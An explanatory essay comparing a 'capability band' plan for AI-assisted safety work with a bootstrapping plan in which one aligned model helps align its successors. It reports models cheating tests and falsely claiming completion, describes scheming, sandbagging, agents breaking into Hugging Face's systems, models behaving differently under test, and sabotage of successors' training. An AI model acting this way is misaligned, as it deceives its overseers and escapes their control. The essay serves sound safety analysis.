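# Two plans for AI-assisted alignment: a capability band across many systems, or one aligned system that aligns its successors

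## Why researchers want AI to help with alignment, and the two plans compared here

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write much of the software that AI companies use to build the next generation of systems, and many alignment researchers want to use them for safety work too. Some are looking for a range of ability in which many AI systems can do many kinds of safety work but none can cause a catastrophe. Others want to align one system well enough that it can do alignment research itself and help align its more capable successor.

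### Alignment, superintelligence and scheming

A model asked to make software pass its tests may instead rewrite the tests so that anything passes, which is an everyday case of misalignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites two figures that developers published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and a reviewer can still catch most such cheating fairly easily. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, thinks training causes the cheating. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that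 current methods produce models that aim for high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), a newspaper explainer, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. Such a system would outperform every living person in software, biology, business strategy and persuasion, as chess programs already do at chess alone. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers dispute both the exact definition and the size of the danger. Christiano pictures billions of agents that think much faster than humans and are better than the best of them at almost everything. Alignment gets harder at that level because people can no longer judge the AI's work, and because a mistake that would be harmless from an ordinary system could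 be impossible to undo.

Scheming is a narrower and worse problem than cheating on tests. A system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal, including by deceiving its overseers. Suppose staff ask a model to search its planned replacement for hidden goals. The model finds one that it shares but reports finding nothing, only because it has worked out that nobody will repeat the search. Bowkis and colleagues state that a system can cheat on isolated tasks without scheming in this sense.

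The distinction affects how closely people must check an AI's work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares an employee who wants good performance reviews and may cut corners to get them with one who is trying to make the company fail. A manager who suspects the second kind has to review the work by a different standard. A schemer can also sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs below its real ability and so withholds good research it could have done. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, but the evidence since then is more worrying. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face's systems and took over the cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents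 did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over fully.

### Why people alone may be too slow

Carlsmith argues for using AI in alignment research because working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a great deal of difficult work, perhaps done quickly, and human researchers are slow and few. He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems help build still better ones faster. In the safety loop, people with safe access to better AI systems use them to get better at handling the next ones. If fast, plentiful AI labour drives the capabilities loop while safety work still depends on human labour, he expects disaster unless the safety problem needs little labour or developers show great restraint.

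His simple picture for a single developer compares the capability of the most powerful system it has built with the level of capability that people know how to make safe. Solving alignment means keeping the first below the second all the way up to superintelligence. Suppose the developer's best system is at 10, the safe level is at 12, and both rise by one point a year. The two-point margin then lasts indefinitely. But if AI labour triples the pace of capability work while safety work continues at the same pace, both reach 13 after one year, and after that the developer is building systems that nobody knows how to make safe. To prevent this, the developer can slow the growth in capability or find a way to raise the safe level faster.

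There is fairly good evidence that AI is already speeding up capabilities work, though most of it comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a more controlled test, each new model tries to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person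 needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The comparison with the human figure is more informative than the size of the speedup, which depends on how inefficient the starting program is.

Few people work on AI safety. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, judged that all of them might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Their work is also slow. To fix even a known fault, such as a model's readiness to deceive, a researcher proposes a training method, runs the experiment, and then checks that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's general ability. Human time still limits this process, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opens by asking whether models, which already contribute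 to the development of their successors, can give alignment researchers the same help.

Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk from June 2026, argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment and that human oversight will break down as the volume of work grows. One reason to expect capabilities to speed up more is that capability researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, score it and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI help with running alignment experiments to arrive without any special effort, because those experiments take nearly the same skills as capability experiments. Deciding what to measure, and what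 a good result would mean, is harder to automate because there is little evidence of whether an answer is right.

Carlsmith considers several ways the labour argument could fail, making AI help unnecessary. Alignment might turn out to be easy, powerful AI might be far off, or governments and companies might agree on a long worldwide pause. AI might also help people build whole brain emulations, working copies of human brains in software, which would give the field human researchers who run at computer speed. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of these. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing so that alignment research can keep up, but says a useful pause needs several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify that the others have stopped. Carlsmith treats restraint and automation as complements, since extra months are worth more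 when a laboratory has fast researchers. He concedes that companies may use the promise of AI-made safety to justify pressing ahead, but argues that people should judge whether the idea works separately from how others use it.

### One laboratory and two plans

Suppose a laboratory has just trained a model that can do research. The model carries out well-specified experiments as well as the staff do and far faster, but it is worse at deciding which questions are worth an experiment. Anthropic described Claude in roughly these terms in June 2026. The laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. Its staff have seen the model cheat on hard tasks, and they have no proof that it is free of hidden goals. They must decide what to use the copies for and what to require of the model before they start.

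Under the first plan, the staff ask whether the model falls inside a capability band, the range of ability in which AI systems do valuable safety work but cannot cause a catastrophe under the limits placed on them. They restrict what the model's copies can reach, monitor them, and try to establish that the worst a copy could do would fall well short of catastrophe. If they can establish this, they assign the copies to many jobs whose results they can check. Some copies run alignment experiments. Others look for security holes in important software, forecast the effects of new systems, or work on hardware that would let governments see who is using large amounts of computing power. An older model, or a narrow one from another company, can take some of the jobs. Carlsmith, who calls the band a "sweet spot", is willing to consider research from a model that is actually scheming, though the prospect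 scares him and he would look for a different plan first.

Under the second plan, which Bowkis and colleagues set out as a sequence, the staff begin by satisfying themselves that the model, call it Agent 0, is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work beside human researchers on alignment techniques for its successor, Agent 1. What comes out at the end is an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely the next system is to be safe. They write it as a conditional probability:

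P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and the process repeats with each successor. Supporters of this bootstrapping plan hope that each step in capability will be small enough for Agent N to do the extra research that Agent N+1 requires. An early milestone is what the researcher Jan Leike called in 2022 an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI aligned enough to speed up alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, expects superintelligence perhaps within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview with him. He says that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence for them at the point where systems pass human level.

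"One system" in this plan means one model, or one line of models, which the laboratory would usually run as many copies. Unlike the members of a large research department, a thousand copies of Agent 0 share the same training and learned parameters, so if one copy has a blind spot, the others probably have it too.

At some point in such a sequence, people may stop playing a meaningful part in ensuring that AI-run safety research is sound. This point is called handoff. It has happened once the copies' reports go straight into the decision to deploy, but not while the laboratory's staff still read the reports and sometimes reject one, however little of the research they do themselves. Carlsmith stresses that a laboratory can have AI researchers as good as the best people without reaching handoff. The research could run at full speed while people examine results as they appear and step in only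 when they find a problem. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage in which the agents do most of the difficult thinking and people judge the results, much as a funding body judges the results of its grants. In their sketch, the laboratory hands over primary responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

The two plans overlap. Carlsmith includes automated alignment research among the uses he has in mind for safe AI labour, so a laboratory working inside the band might have its copies run exactly the experiments that a bootstrapping laboratory would want. But the laboratories rely on different things for safety, so the same mistake affects them differently. If the staff are wrong about the model's aims and it is scheming, the band laboratory's limits and checks should still prevent a catastrophe, provided the staff built them with a schemer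 in mind. In the bootstrapping plan, the mistake carries over into the safety assessment of Agent 1, because a schemer helped to produce that assessment. If the staff are right about the model's aims but have underestimated its abilities, the band laboratory can no longer count on its limits to hold. For the bootstrapping laboratory this is mostly good news, since its trustworthy researcher is better than expected. Before switching the copies on, the band laboratory would therefore mainly want to test what the model could do if it tried to cause harm, while the bootstrapping laboratory would mainly want to test whether it would try.

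## The case for a capability band: many systems, many safety tasks

People who favour working inside a capability band think that AI systems can do a great deal of safety work before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith considers AIs to be inside the band when they cannot do catastrophic harm and people are getting a lot of useful, high-quality work out of them. He adds that the first condition covers harm "via options made available by their research itself".

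That addition matters because an AI can do damage through work that people accept. Suppose a laboratory runs a model on machines with no outside connection, so it cannot copy itself elsewhere. The model designs a training method, and the staff use it to train the next system. If the method gives that system a hidden goal, the model has caused harm without escaping. The laboratory therefore has to control what the model can reach and be careful about how it uses the model's results.

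Carlsmith describes what a laboratory would need in a hard case, where scheming AIs do its alignment research. Its checks would have to be strong enough to show that the work matches a top human expert's and is free of sabotage. It would also need ways to stop the AIs from sandbagging, and limits that prevent other dangerous actions, such as manipulating the staff. These conditions are easier to meet if the model is not scheming or the results are easier to check.

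### How the edges of the band move

The band has a lower edge, the ability at which a system starts to do valuable work on a task, and an upper edge, the ability at which it could cause a catastrophe despite the limits on it. A system is inside the band for a task if:

lower edge for the task < ability of the system < upper edge for the task

Rating ability with a single number is a simplification, since a model may be excellent at chip design and poor at deceiving people, but it helps to show why the band depends on more than the model. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI to find security holes in hospital software. Models start to write useful reports at level 6, and at level 8 they could break out of the test environment and spread to other computers, so a level 9 model is too dangerous to use. If engineers move the test to isolated machines, the upper edge of the band might rise to 10, which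 would put the same model inside it. If someone later connects those machines to the internet for convenience, the model is outside the band again.

The upper edge also depends on how well defended the rest of the world is. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes a fictional company that expects to build AI powerful enough to transform society within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Karnofsky suggests that the company could use safe systems to repair security holes that a misaligned system would exploit, and could give companies and governments tools to watch for dangerous activity. Safe systems would also compete with misaligned ones for money and influence. He thinks this would work only if the safe systems and the people behind them were together at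 least as powerful as the less safe systems that others deploy. Because those systems keep improving, the company might have to repeat the effort many times, with each round giving it time to prepare the next.

Other defences can also take away one of an AI's routes to catastrophe without changing its abilities. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests AI screening to stop people from making dangerous new viruses, and AI surveillance to detect outbreaks early enough to contain them. Carlsmith also counts strengthening the wider world as part of making AI safe, although he puts alignment research at the centre.

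People can move the band's lower edge down by making better use of the models they have. Carlsmith points out that AIs are generally much better at tasks that people work hard to make them good at, for example by collecting training examples and building suitable software around the model. A model may know enough to spot a mistake in a government's emergency plan, for instance, but do so unreliably until someone trains it on past decisions with their mistakes marked. Forethought recommends collecting such data, along with reliable ways to score performance on safety tasks. It considers this worthwhile even if the next generation of models makes the work obsolete, provided the improvement comes at a critical time.

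How long a developer spends inside the band depends on the speed of progress. If the band is two points wide and the developer's best system gains one point a year, it stays in the band for two years. If progress triples, it stays for eight months. Lowering the band's lower edge by half a point adds six months in the slow case but only two months in the fast one. Forethought makes the related argument that a tool for repairing security holes is much more useful if it arrives before the tool that exploits them, and that a small speed-up could be enough to change which comes first. A developer can also stay in the band longer by choosing not to build or use a stronger system.

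Neither Karnofsky nor Forethought states Carlsmith's two conditions. Karnofsky wants the company's systems to be reliably honest and willing to let people correct them or shut them down, so he relies more on good motives than the band requires. Forethought is mainly concerned with which applications to speed up, and says much less about containing the AI that runs them. Both share Carlsmith's belief that AI can reduce the danger through many kinds of work besides alignment research.

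### The safety tasks and how people would check them

Carlsmith divides research by how people can tell whether it is good. Some research has a measurable target, such as reducing a model's error in predicting text. Biology and physics usually have no single target, but researchers can run experiments and check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people have neither kind of test when they need to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate. The categories depend on how people check a result, whatever skill it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as ordinary science here because others could test its predictions.

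Alignment research includes work of all these kinds. An AI could produce a training method and measurements showing that a model cheats less often after the training. Staff can rerun the measurements, but a better score may mislead them. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the cheating without removing it. An AI could also propose an explanation of how a model works inside. Carlsmith also cites Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal steps by which a model worked backwards to a false answer, then altered those steps to test whether they caused the behaviour. Researchers could test an AI's explanation the same way.

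Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work like this. The experiments run at computer speed, and researchers can read and alter any part of a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, such as a new theory of what makes something an agent, or an overall argument that a system is safe to deploy. An AI could write hundreds of such arguments, but human experts would have to judge them, and they already disagree about which alignment research is good.

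A forecasting AI would produce probabilities, such as a 20% chance that a company releases a certain kind of model by June. People can wait and compare the forecasts with events. If the AI gives 20% to a hundred separate events, about twenty should happen. To test models without waiting, Carlsmith suggests asking them about events that happened after their training data ends or, at much greater cost, training a model only on data up to an earlier date and asking it about the years that followed. Forethought adds that rivals who trust a forecaster with a strong record could use it to agree on what to expect. These tests are most informative about events that happen often. If an AI has done well on 500 questions about next month, that is good evidence about its next such forecast, but much weaker evidence about its forecast of an AI takeover, which has never happened.

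Evaluating how dangerous a particular AI system is may be harder than forecasting. Carlsmith thinks most safety tasks are easier to check than alignment research, especially its conceptual part, but he notes in a footnote that risk evaluation may be an exception because the two overlap so much. If an AI reports a way to make a new model deceive its users, staff can repeat the demonstration. Karnofsky thinks such demonstrations could help companies and governments agree to avoid risky systems. But if the AI reports that it found nothing, staff cannot easily tell whether the new model is safe or the search was poor. This is a problem for the band view, because a laboratory needs risk evaluation to find the band's upper edge. The laboratory would do better to rely on people for this evaluation, along with weaker systems that it already has good reason to consider safe.

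Cybersecurity offers some of the clearest checks. An AI would report a security hole, demonstrate how an attacker could use it, and write a repair. An engineer can run the attack, install the repair, run the attack again and confirm that the software still works. This shows that the hole was real, but a scheming AI could still keep other holes secret for its own use. Running several unrelated models on the same software would reduce this risk, since one model may report what another withholds. Forethought expects better information security to limit the spread of powerful models and make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a laboratory, which would raise the upper edge of the capability band for other tasks. But a system that is good at finding holes is also good at exploiting them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

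Monitoring computing power would help governments enforce limits on AI development, because training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips. An AI could design a mechanism inside the chip that records how much computing its owner does, and software that lets inspectors verify the record. Karnofsky wants such a mechanism to reveal risky behaviour while protecting trade secrets and privacy as far as possible. Forethought suggests that AI systems could act as arms inspectors, if both sides trusted them not to leak what they saw. Engineers can test a chip, prove mathematically that parts of the design meet their specification, and pay independent teams to try to defeat it. It is harder to show that a determined government will not find a way around it years later.

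Two governments may both want to slow AI development and still fail to agree, because neither trusts the other or because their negotiators run out of time. An AI could compare a very large number of possible agreements and estimate which ones each side would accept. Negotiators can decide whether they like a proposed treaty, but judging whether it would work takes the kind of political argument that Carlsmith considers hard to evaluate. Coordination tools can also do harm while working as designed. Forethought warns that they could help a small group take power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead rivals to extort one another with credible threats or lock humanity into choices it is not yet wise enough to make. Carlsmith suggests that using AI in a military role to enforce limits on AI development could be unusually dangerous. This would bring an AI close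 to weapons, so the upper edge of the band could be much lower for this task than for designing chips.

AI could also help produce better human researchers, through brain emulation or other ways of enhancing people's abilities. The AI would work on the biology, the scanning methods and the software, and neuroscientists could check the results by experiment, for instance by comparing a simulated piece of tissue with the original. Carlsmith takes this path seriously because enhanced humans might have human-like values by default, while developers have to work out how to give such values to an AI. Some people also consider biological research safer work for an AI than alignment research, which may require it to think about human psychology, computer security and ways of escaping control.

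Carlsmith agrees that the narrower subject is an advantage, but thinks it is smaller than it appears. Companies train leading models on internet text that covers all these subjects, so keeping a model from learning about them would require a very different kind of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to automate alignment, thinks that even a very capable AI that understood only biology would probably be fatal. Speed is another problem. Technologies such as brain-computer interfaces would take time to develop, and people using them would still think at biological speed. Emulations could run much faster, but Carlsmith expects that even a crash programme to build them would probably require significant restraint in AI development.

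### What the view asks of the first systems

For any task, the first systems need enough skill to be useful. Their developers must be able to get them to use that skill and check the results, and the systems must have no way to cause a catastrophe while they work. No single system has to meet these requirements for every task. A model that is good at finding faults in chip designs can be useless at diplomacy, and the laboratory can give the two jobs to different systems or wait to automate one of them.

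This flexibility helps with one of the obstacles that Carlsmith describes. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work, so developers may struggle to train an AI to do alignment research well. Cybersecurity has a long record of known vulnerabilities and fixes, so a laboratory could get valuable security work from a system that was still mediocre at alignment research. More general obstacles remain, because each use takes staff, money, computing power and time, and a plan with six uses needs enough for all six.

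Using several systems also lets developers choose less dangerous ones. Karnofsky suggests training some systems to plan only a few steps ahead, and rewarding others for plans that people approve of but rarely or never for the results. These systems would be less useful than the company's best model, but they might be good enough for some tasks and could help check the work of stronger systems. Although alignment research has a long-term aim, Carlsmith argues that an AI helping with one experiment may not need long-term aims of its own or a detailed understanding of its own situation, and he thinks a system needs both to scheme. His critics doubt that research ability will stay separate from these traits. Some argue that an AI able to do science at the level of the best humans would start to reflect on what it really wants and turn against its developers. If they are right, narrow systems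 can still do routine work, but AI would become too dangerous before it could do the most valuable research.

Using AI for safety work saves little time if checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. Suppose ten researchers each work 40 hours a week, and an experiment takes one person 40 hours. Without AI, they finish ten experiments a week. If AI does the experiments and a person needs four hours to check each one, they can finish a hundred. If checking takes 30 hours, they can finish only thirteen. The researcher Ajeya Cotra described the resulting dilemma in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A laboratory that checks everything slows its own progress, while one that stops checking before it has good reason to rely on the AIs may hand them the power to take over.

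How a system presents its work affects how hard that work is to check. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available. It might give factory workers a list of instructions that nobody understands, and point out that its instructions have worked before. Or it might explain the engineering well enough that a team of people could work out the rest themselves. The panels might be equally good, but only the second answer lets people look for hidden problems before they build anything. Developers who reward AIs only for results give them no reason to explain their work this way.

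An AI's motives matter most where the checks are weak. If an AI reports a security hole and an engineer reproduces it, the report is useful even if the AI wrote it only to earn a high score. But if an AI argues that a new model is safe and experts cannot tell whether the argument is flawed, it matters a great deal whether the AI was trying to tell the truth. Good motives would also help with the easier tasks, since an AI that wants the work to succeed will report further holes without being asked. The band view therefore treats good motives as desirable everywhere but necessary only for some tasks, although writers disagree about how far checking can replace trust. The upper edge of the band also has to hold for all the uses together, because a laboratory that is careless in one use is exposed even if it is safe in the others.

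### Practical objections

Carlsmith's second appendix answers several objections about carrying out the plan, including that companies would use it as cover for reckless development. He separates the plan's merits from its abuse and says that people should look for other ways to limit the abuse. But anyone deciding whether to promote the plan has to consider the consequences, and he does not describe any ways to limit them. Cotra says that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve using AI more as it improves, so companies could already use the plan as cover. The two conditions offer some protection, because outsiders can ask a company to show what its systems could do under their current limits and how much useful safety work they have produced. A company that could not show both would have no claim to be working inside the band.

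Another objection is that the work would speed up AI capabilities. Carlsmith gives three answers. Safety researchers can concentrate on making full use of AI labour once it exists, which does not require making it arrive sooner. When they speed up a particular application, they can choose one that has little in common with general capabilities research. And companies already spend so much money and effort on capabilities that safety researchers would add relatively little.

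These answers are convincing for a small group that builds a forecasting tool or a program for repairing old software. They are weaker for a leading AI company that automates alignment experiments, because those experiments overlap heavily with capabilities experiments and the company accounts for a large share of the total effort. The claim that each contribution is small also becomes less reassuring as more people rely on it.

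Some critics worry that the plan will distract people from slowing AI development. Carlsmith replies that using AI for safety deserves at least a substantial share of the effort, so it is not a distraction. This will not persuade anyone who thinks it deserves a much smaller share. Others warn that people may automate tasks too early and waste time on problems that the next model would make easy. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen and does not propose a particular split between automating safety work and doing it directly. Forethought also advises against doing by hand what AI will soon do easily, but thinks that using AI slightly before it seems worthwhile can teach people how to automate their work.

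Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that people will become complacent, believing that AI will solve the safety problem and overlooking how much they still have to do themselves, particularly before automation. He answers that developers need detailed plans for handing work over responsibly. This is good advice, but it does little to remove the pressure to check less. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound reports will probably read the next one less carefully, and a company in a hurry may welcome the time saved.

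The objection about harmful delegation applies even if the AIs behave well. People who hand over safety work may gradually understand less of it, depend more on the AIs and run into problems nobody foresaw, which could make it easier to lose control later. Carlsmith worries about this a little, but thinks that getting the benefits of AI early may mean accepting some downsides. If the AIs are behaving broadly as people intend, he expects the safety benefits to outweigh those downsides.

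That reply is reasonable when people have good reason to trust the AIs, but it is much weaker when they do not, and the band is supposed to allow useful work even then. The band relies on people being able to check results and enforce limits. If staff lose the skills to do this, the range of AI work they can safely use shrinks, and a laboratory could leave the band even if its AIs' abilities stay the same.

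*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) contains a recommendation that would help to prevent this. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and of why they consider them safe, even as AI takes over more of that work. A laboratory that did this would have to keep enough people who can do the work themselves and give them time to study what the AIs have done, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

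## The case for bootstrapping: one sufficiently aligned system that helps align its successors

Systems inside the capability band can repair software and run experiments, but somebody still has to align the systems above the band, and people may not be able to do that alone. Under the bootstrapping plan, people would share that work with a chain of AI systems, each helping to align the next, up to superintelligence.

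### From seed AI to an automated alignment researcher

Early discussions of superintelligence often featured a "seed AI", a system that falls well short of superintelligence but can improve its own design. People would give it good goals, and it would keep them while it rebuilt itself into something far more capable. A system whose goal is to cure diseases can work out that a version of itself without that goal would cure fewer, so it has a reason to avoid losing it. The same reasoning makes an early mistake very serious, because a seed AI with the wrong goals would protect those too. Carlsmith calls the aligned seed AI the "most classic default picture" of the route to safe superintelligence. He counts it as a form of automated alignment research, since the system itself has to keep each new version aligned.

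In later proposals, people help each system train its successor. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a way of training an AI on questions that are too hard for a person to answer. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the AI, and combines their answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved AI can take on harder pieces in the next round. To judge a long safety report, for example, someone might ask different copies to check the calculations and the experiments, then train the next version to judge the whole report. Carlsmith doubts that every task divides so neatly. He cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than having one person do them.

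Leike's alignment MVP was a more modest goal. In 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, he pointed out that people may or may not be able to find a complete solution unaided. A laboratory can build the MVP without settling that question and leave the complete solution to people and AI working together later. He also thought that the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so a laboratory with an alignment MVP could make faster progress by buying more computing power.

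OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023, when it set up a superalignment team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date and said that OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort.

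The plan had three steps. First, the team would train the researcher by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and would study how the resulting model behaved on tasks that nobody could judge. Second, it would validate the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Third, it would stress-test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that it could detect the worst of them. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger thezvi objected that a human-level AI researcher already sounds dangerous, even if it cannot do everything a person can, so the team would meet some of the problems of superintelligence at the first step. For instance, if the team punished a model whenever it detected bad behaviour, the model might learn to deceive the team.

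Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the strategy as "now abandoned". It still recommends drawing up research agendas and experimental protocols before automated researchers arrive. Its advice is for a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

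OpenAI has kept this ambition but broadened it to AI research in general, with alignment as only one use. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gave priority to automated alignment research and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), quotes Pachocki's admission that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree".

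Anthropic runs experiments on automated alignment research, while Google DeepMind treats it as an option. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that DeepMind may have to give AI more safety tasks if AI starts to accelerate its own development. They say a developer could adapt their approach to produce an AI safety researcher, though they did not design it mainly for that purpose.

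### How one system would help to align the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe more precisely than any of these statements what copies of Agent 0, the first system in their sequence, would do. Suppose a laboratory trusts Agent 0 and has trained its successor, Agent 1, but not yet put it to work. Some copies of Agent 0 build situations in which Agent 1 could cheat or lie, and read the records of what it does. Others look for training methods that improve Agent 1's scores on measures of alignment. The human researchers choose the measures and the direction of the research, and decide what the results imply. If Agent 1's honesty score rises, for example, they have to judge whether it has become more honest or has only learned to do well on the test.

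Even at this early stage, Agent 0 makes many small decisions, such as which kinds of bad behaviour to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous record. These decisions affect the larger judgements people make. Later, the agents also invent the measures, propose the research directions, and write more and more of the overall safety assessment.

The assessment has to be calibrated and show a low risk. If a laboratory is calibrated, about 99 of every 100 agents it rates 99% likely to be safe will be safe. But a calibrated laboratory may estimate that Agent 1 has a 30% chance of scheming, in which case it should not deploy the agent. People can check whether a weather forecaster is calibrated by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the weather, but a laboratory will assess only a handful of successors, so it cannot build up that kind of record.

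If Agent 1 will also do alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues add that the laboratory needs a second estimate:

P(people can assess Agent 1's research well enough to judge Agent 2 | evidence)

Even if Agent 1 has excellent intentions, the sequence could stop because nobody can follow its arguments about Agent 2. The laboratory should therefore deploy Agent 1 as a researcher only if both estimates are good enough.

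The plan can fail at the start if the laboratory is wrong to trust Agent 0. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent could pass its misalignment on by slowing down or subverting research on reducing misalignment, tampering with the successor's training data, or sabotaging the tests so that the developer never notices the problem. The plan can also fail if the researchers and Agent 0 do not find a way to align Agent 1. This failure is much safer because the laboratory knows it has failed and can hold Agent 1 back, if it is willing to do so while its competitors continue. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a laboratory that fails without knowing it, because the research looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors.

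### Why the steps have to be small

The hope that each system can help align the next holds only while the steps stay small enough. Call the largest gap in capability that a system can help people cross its reach. If a laboratory starts at capability 10, wants to get to 20, and every system has a reach of 2, it needs five steps. But alignment may get harder faster than the systems get better at it. If the reach halves each time, the steps add up to:

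2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

The laboratory never gets past 14, however many successors it builds. There is no established way to measure a real system's reach, so the plan relies on a guess about how quickly alignment gets harder.

A small step in capability can still happen very fast. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they do not assume a limit on how much progress can happen in a month. Without sudden jumps, a developer can test its methods on each system and correct them, but it may not have time to do so. If AI help shortens the gap between Agent 0 and Agent 1 from a year to a month, Agent 0 has a month to do the alignment research.

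A small gain in general ability can also bring a specific ability that makes the old tests unreliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour during them. If Agent 1 can do this and Agent 0 could not, a test that gave good evidence about Agent 0 may give little evidence about Agent 1. Carlsmith accepts that new abilities bring new problems, but expects researchers to be able to study the new system itself, as long as it does not immediately have a way to take over. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on systems below human level, where mistakes are easier to spot and matter less. The step past human level could therefore be much harder than its size suggests.

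The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has developed a second version of the plan, which Carlsmith compares with his own. Clymer aims for an AI that people could trust to replace human safety researchers entirely. It would have to be more capable than those researchers and at least as trustworthy. It could then build a more capable system and hand the work over to that system.

To show how trust could pass along such a chain, Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months. Many copies of this simulation help create a simulation of the same expert working for six months, which helps create one that works for twelve. Eventually the simulations can do decades of work. Each judges only a slightly more capable successor. If the successor behaves well in tests, Clymer sees little reason for it to behave very differently on slightly longer tasks, unless it has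 been faking good behavior. People would therefore mainly have to make sure that the early simulations were not faking.

Clymer thinks small errors might not add up along the chain, because the systems might notice and repair each other's faults. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push, but says he does not know whether alignment works this way. This kind of correction is less likely if the copies all have the same faults, so he would want a varied population of systems.

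One critic replied that several people working for three months cannot always do what one person does in six, because some tasks have to happen in order. Clymer agreed that his example was probably far from the best method, and said he had chosen it to show how safety could survive several handovers. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer answered that the chain depends on trust, because each simulation would control its successor during short trials and then trust it to build the next one. This works only if the first simulation is trustworthy, and Yudkowsky doubts that a developer could train an AI to simulate someone like him without the AI becoming dangerous.

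### What the plan asks of the first system

Agent 0 needs to be good at research, free of scheming, and able to help judge a successor slightly more capable than itself. The laboratory also has to keep that successor from being too much more capable than Agent 0. Some of these requirements are closer to being met than others.

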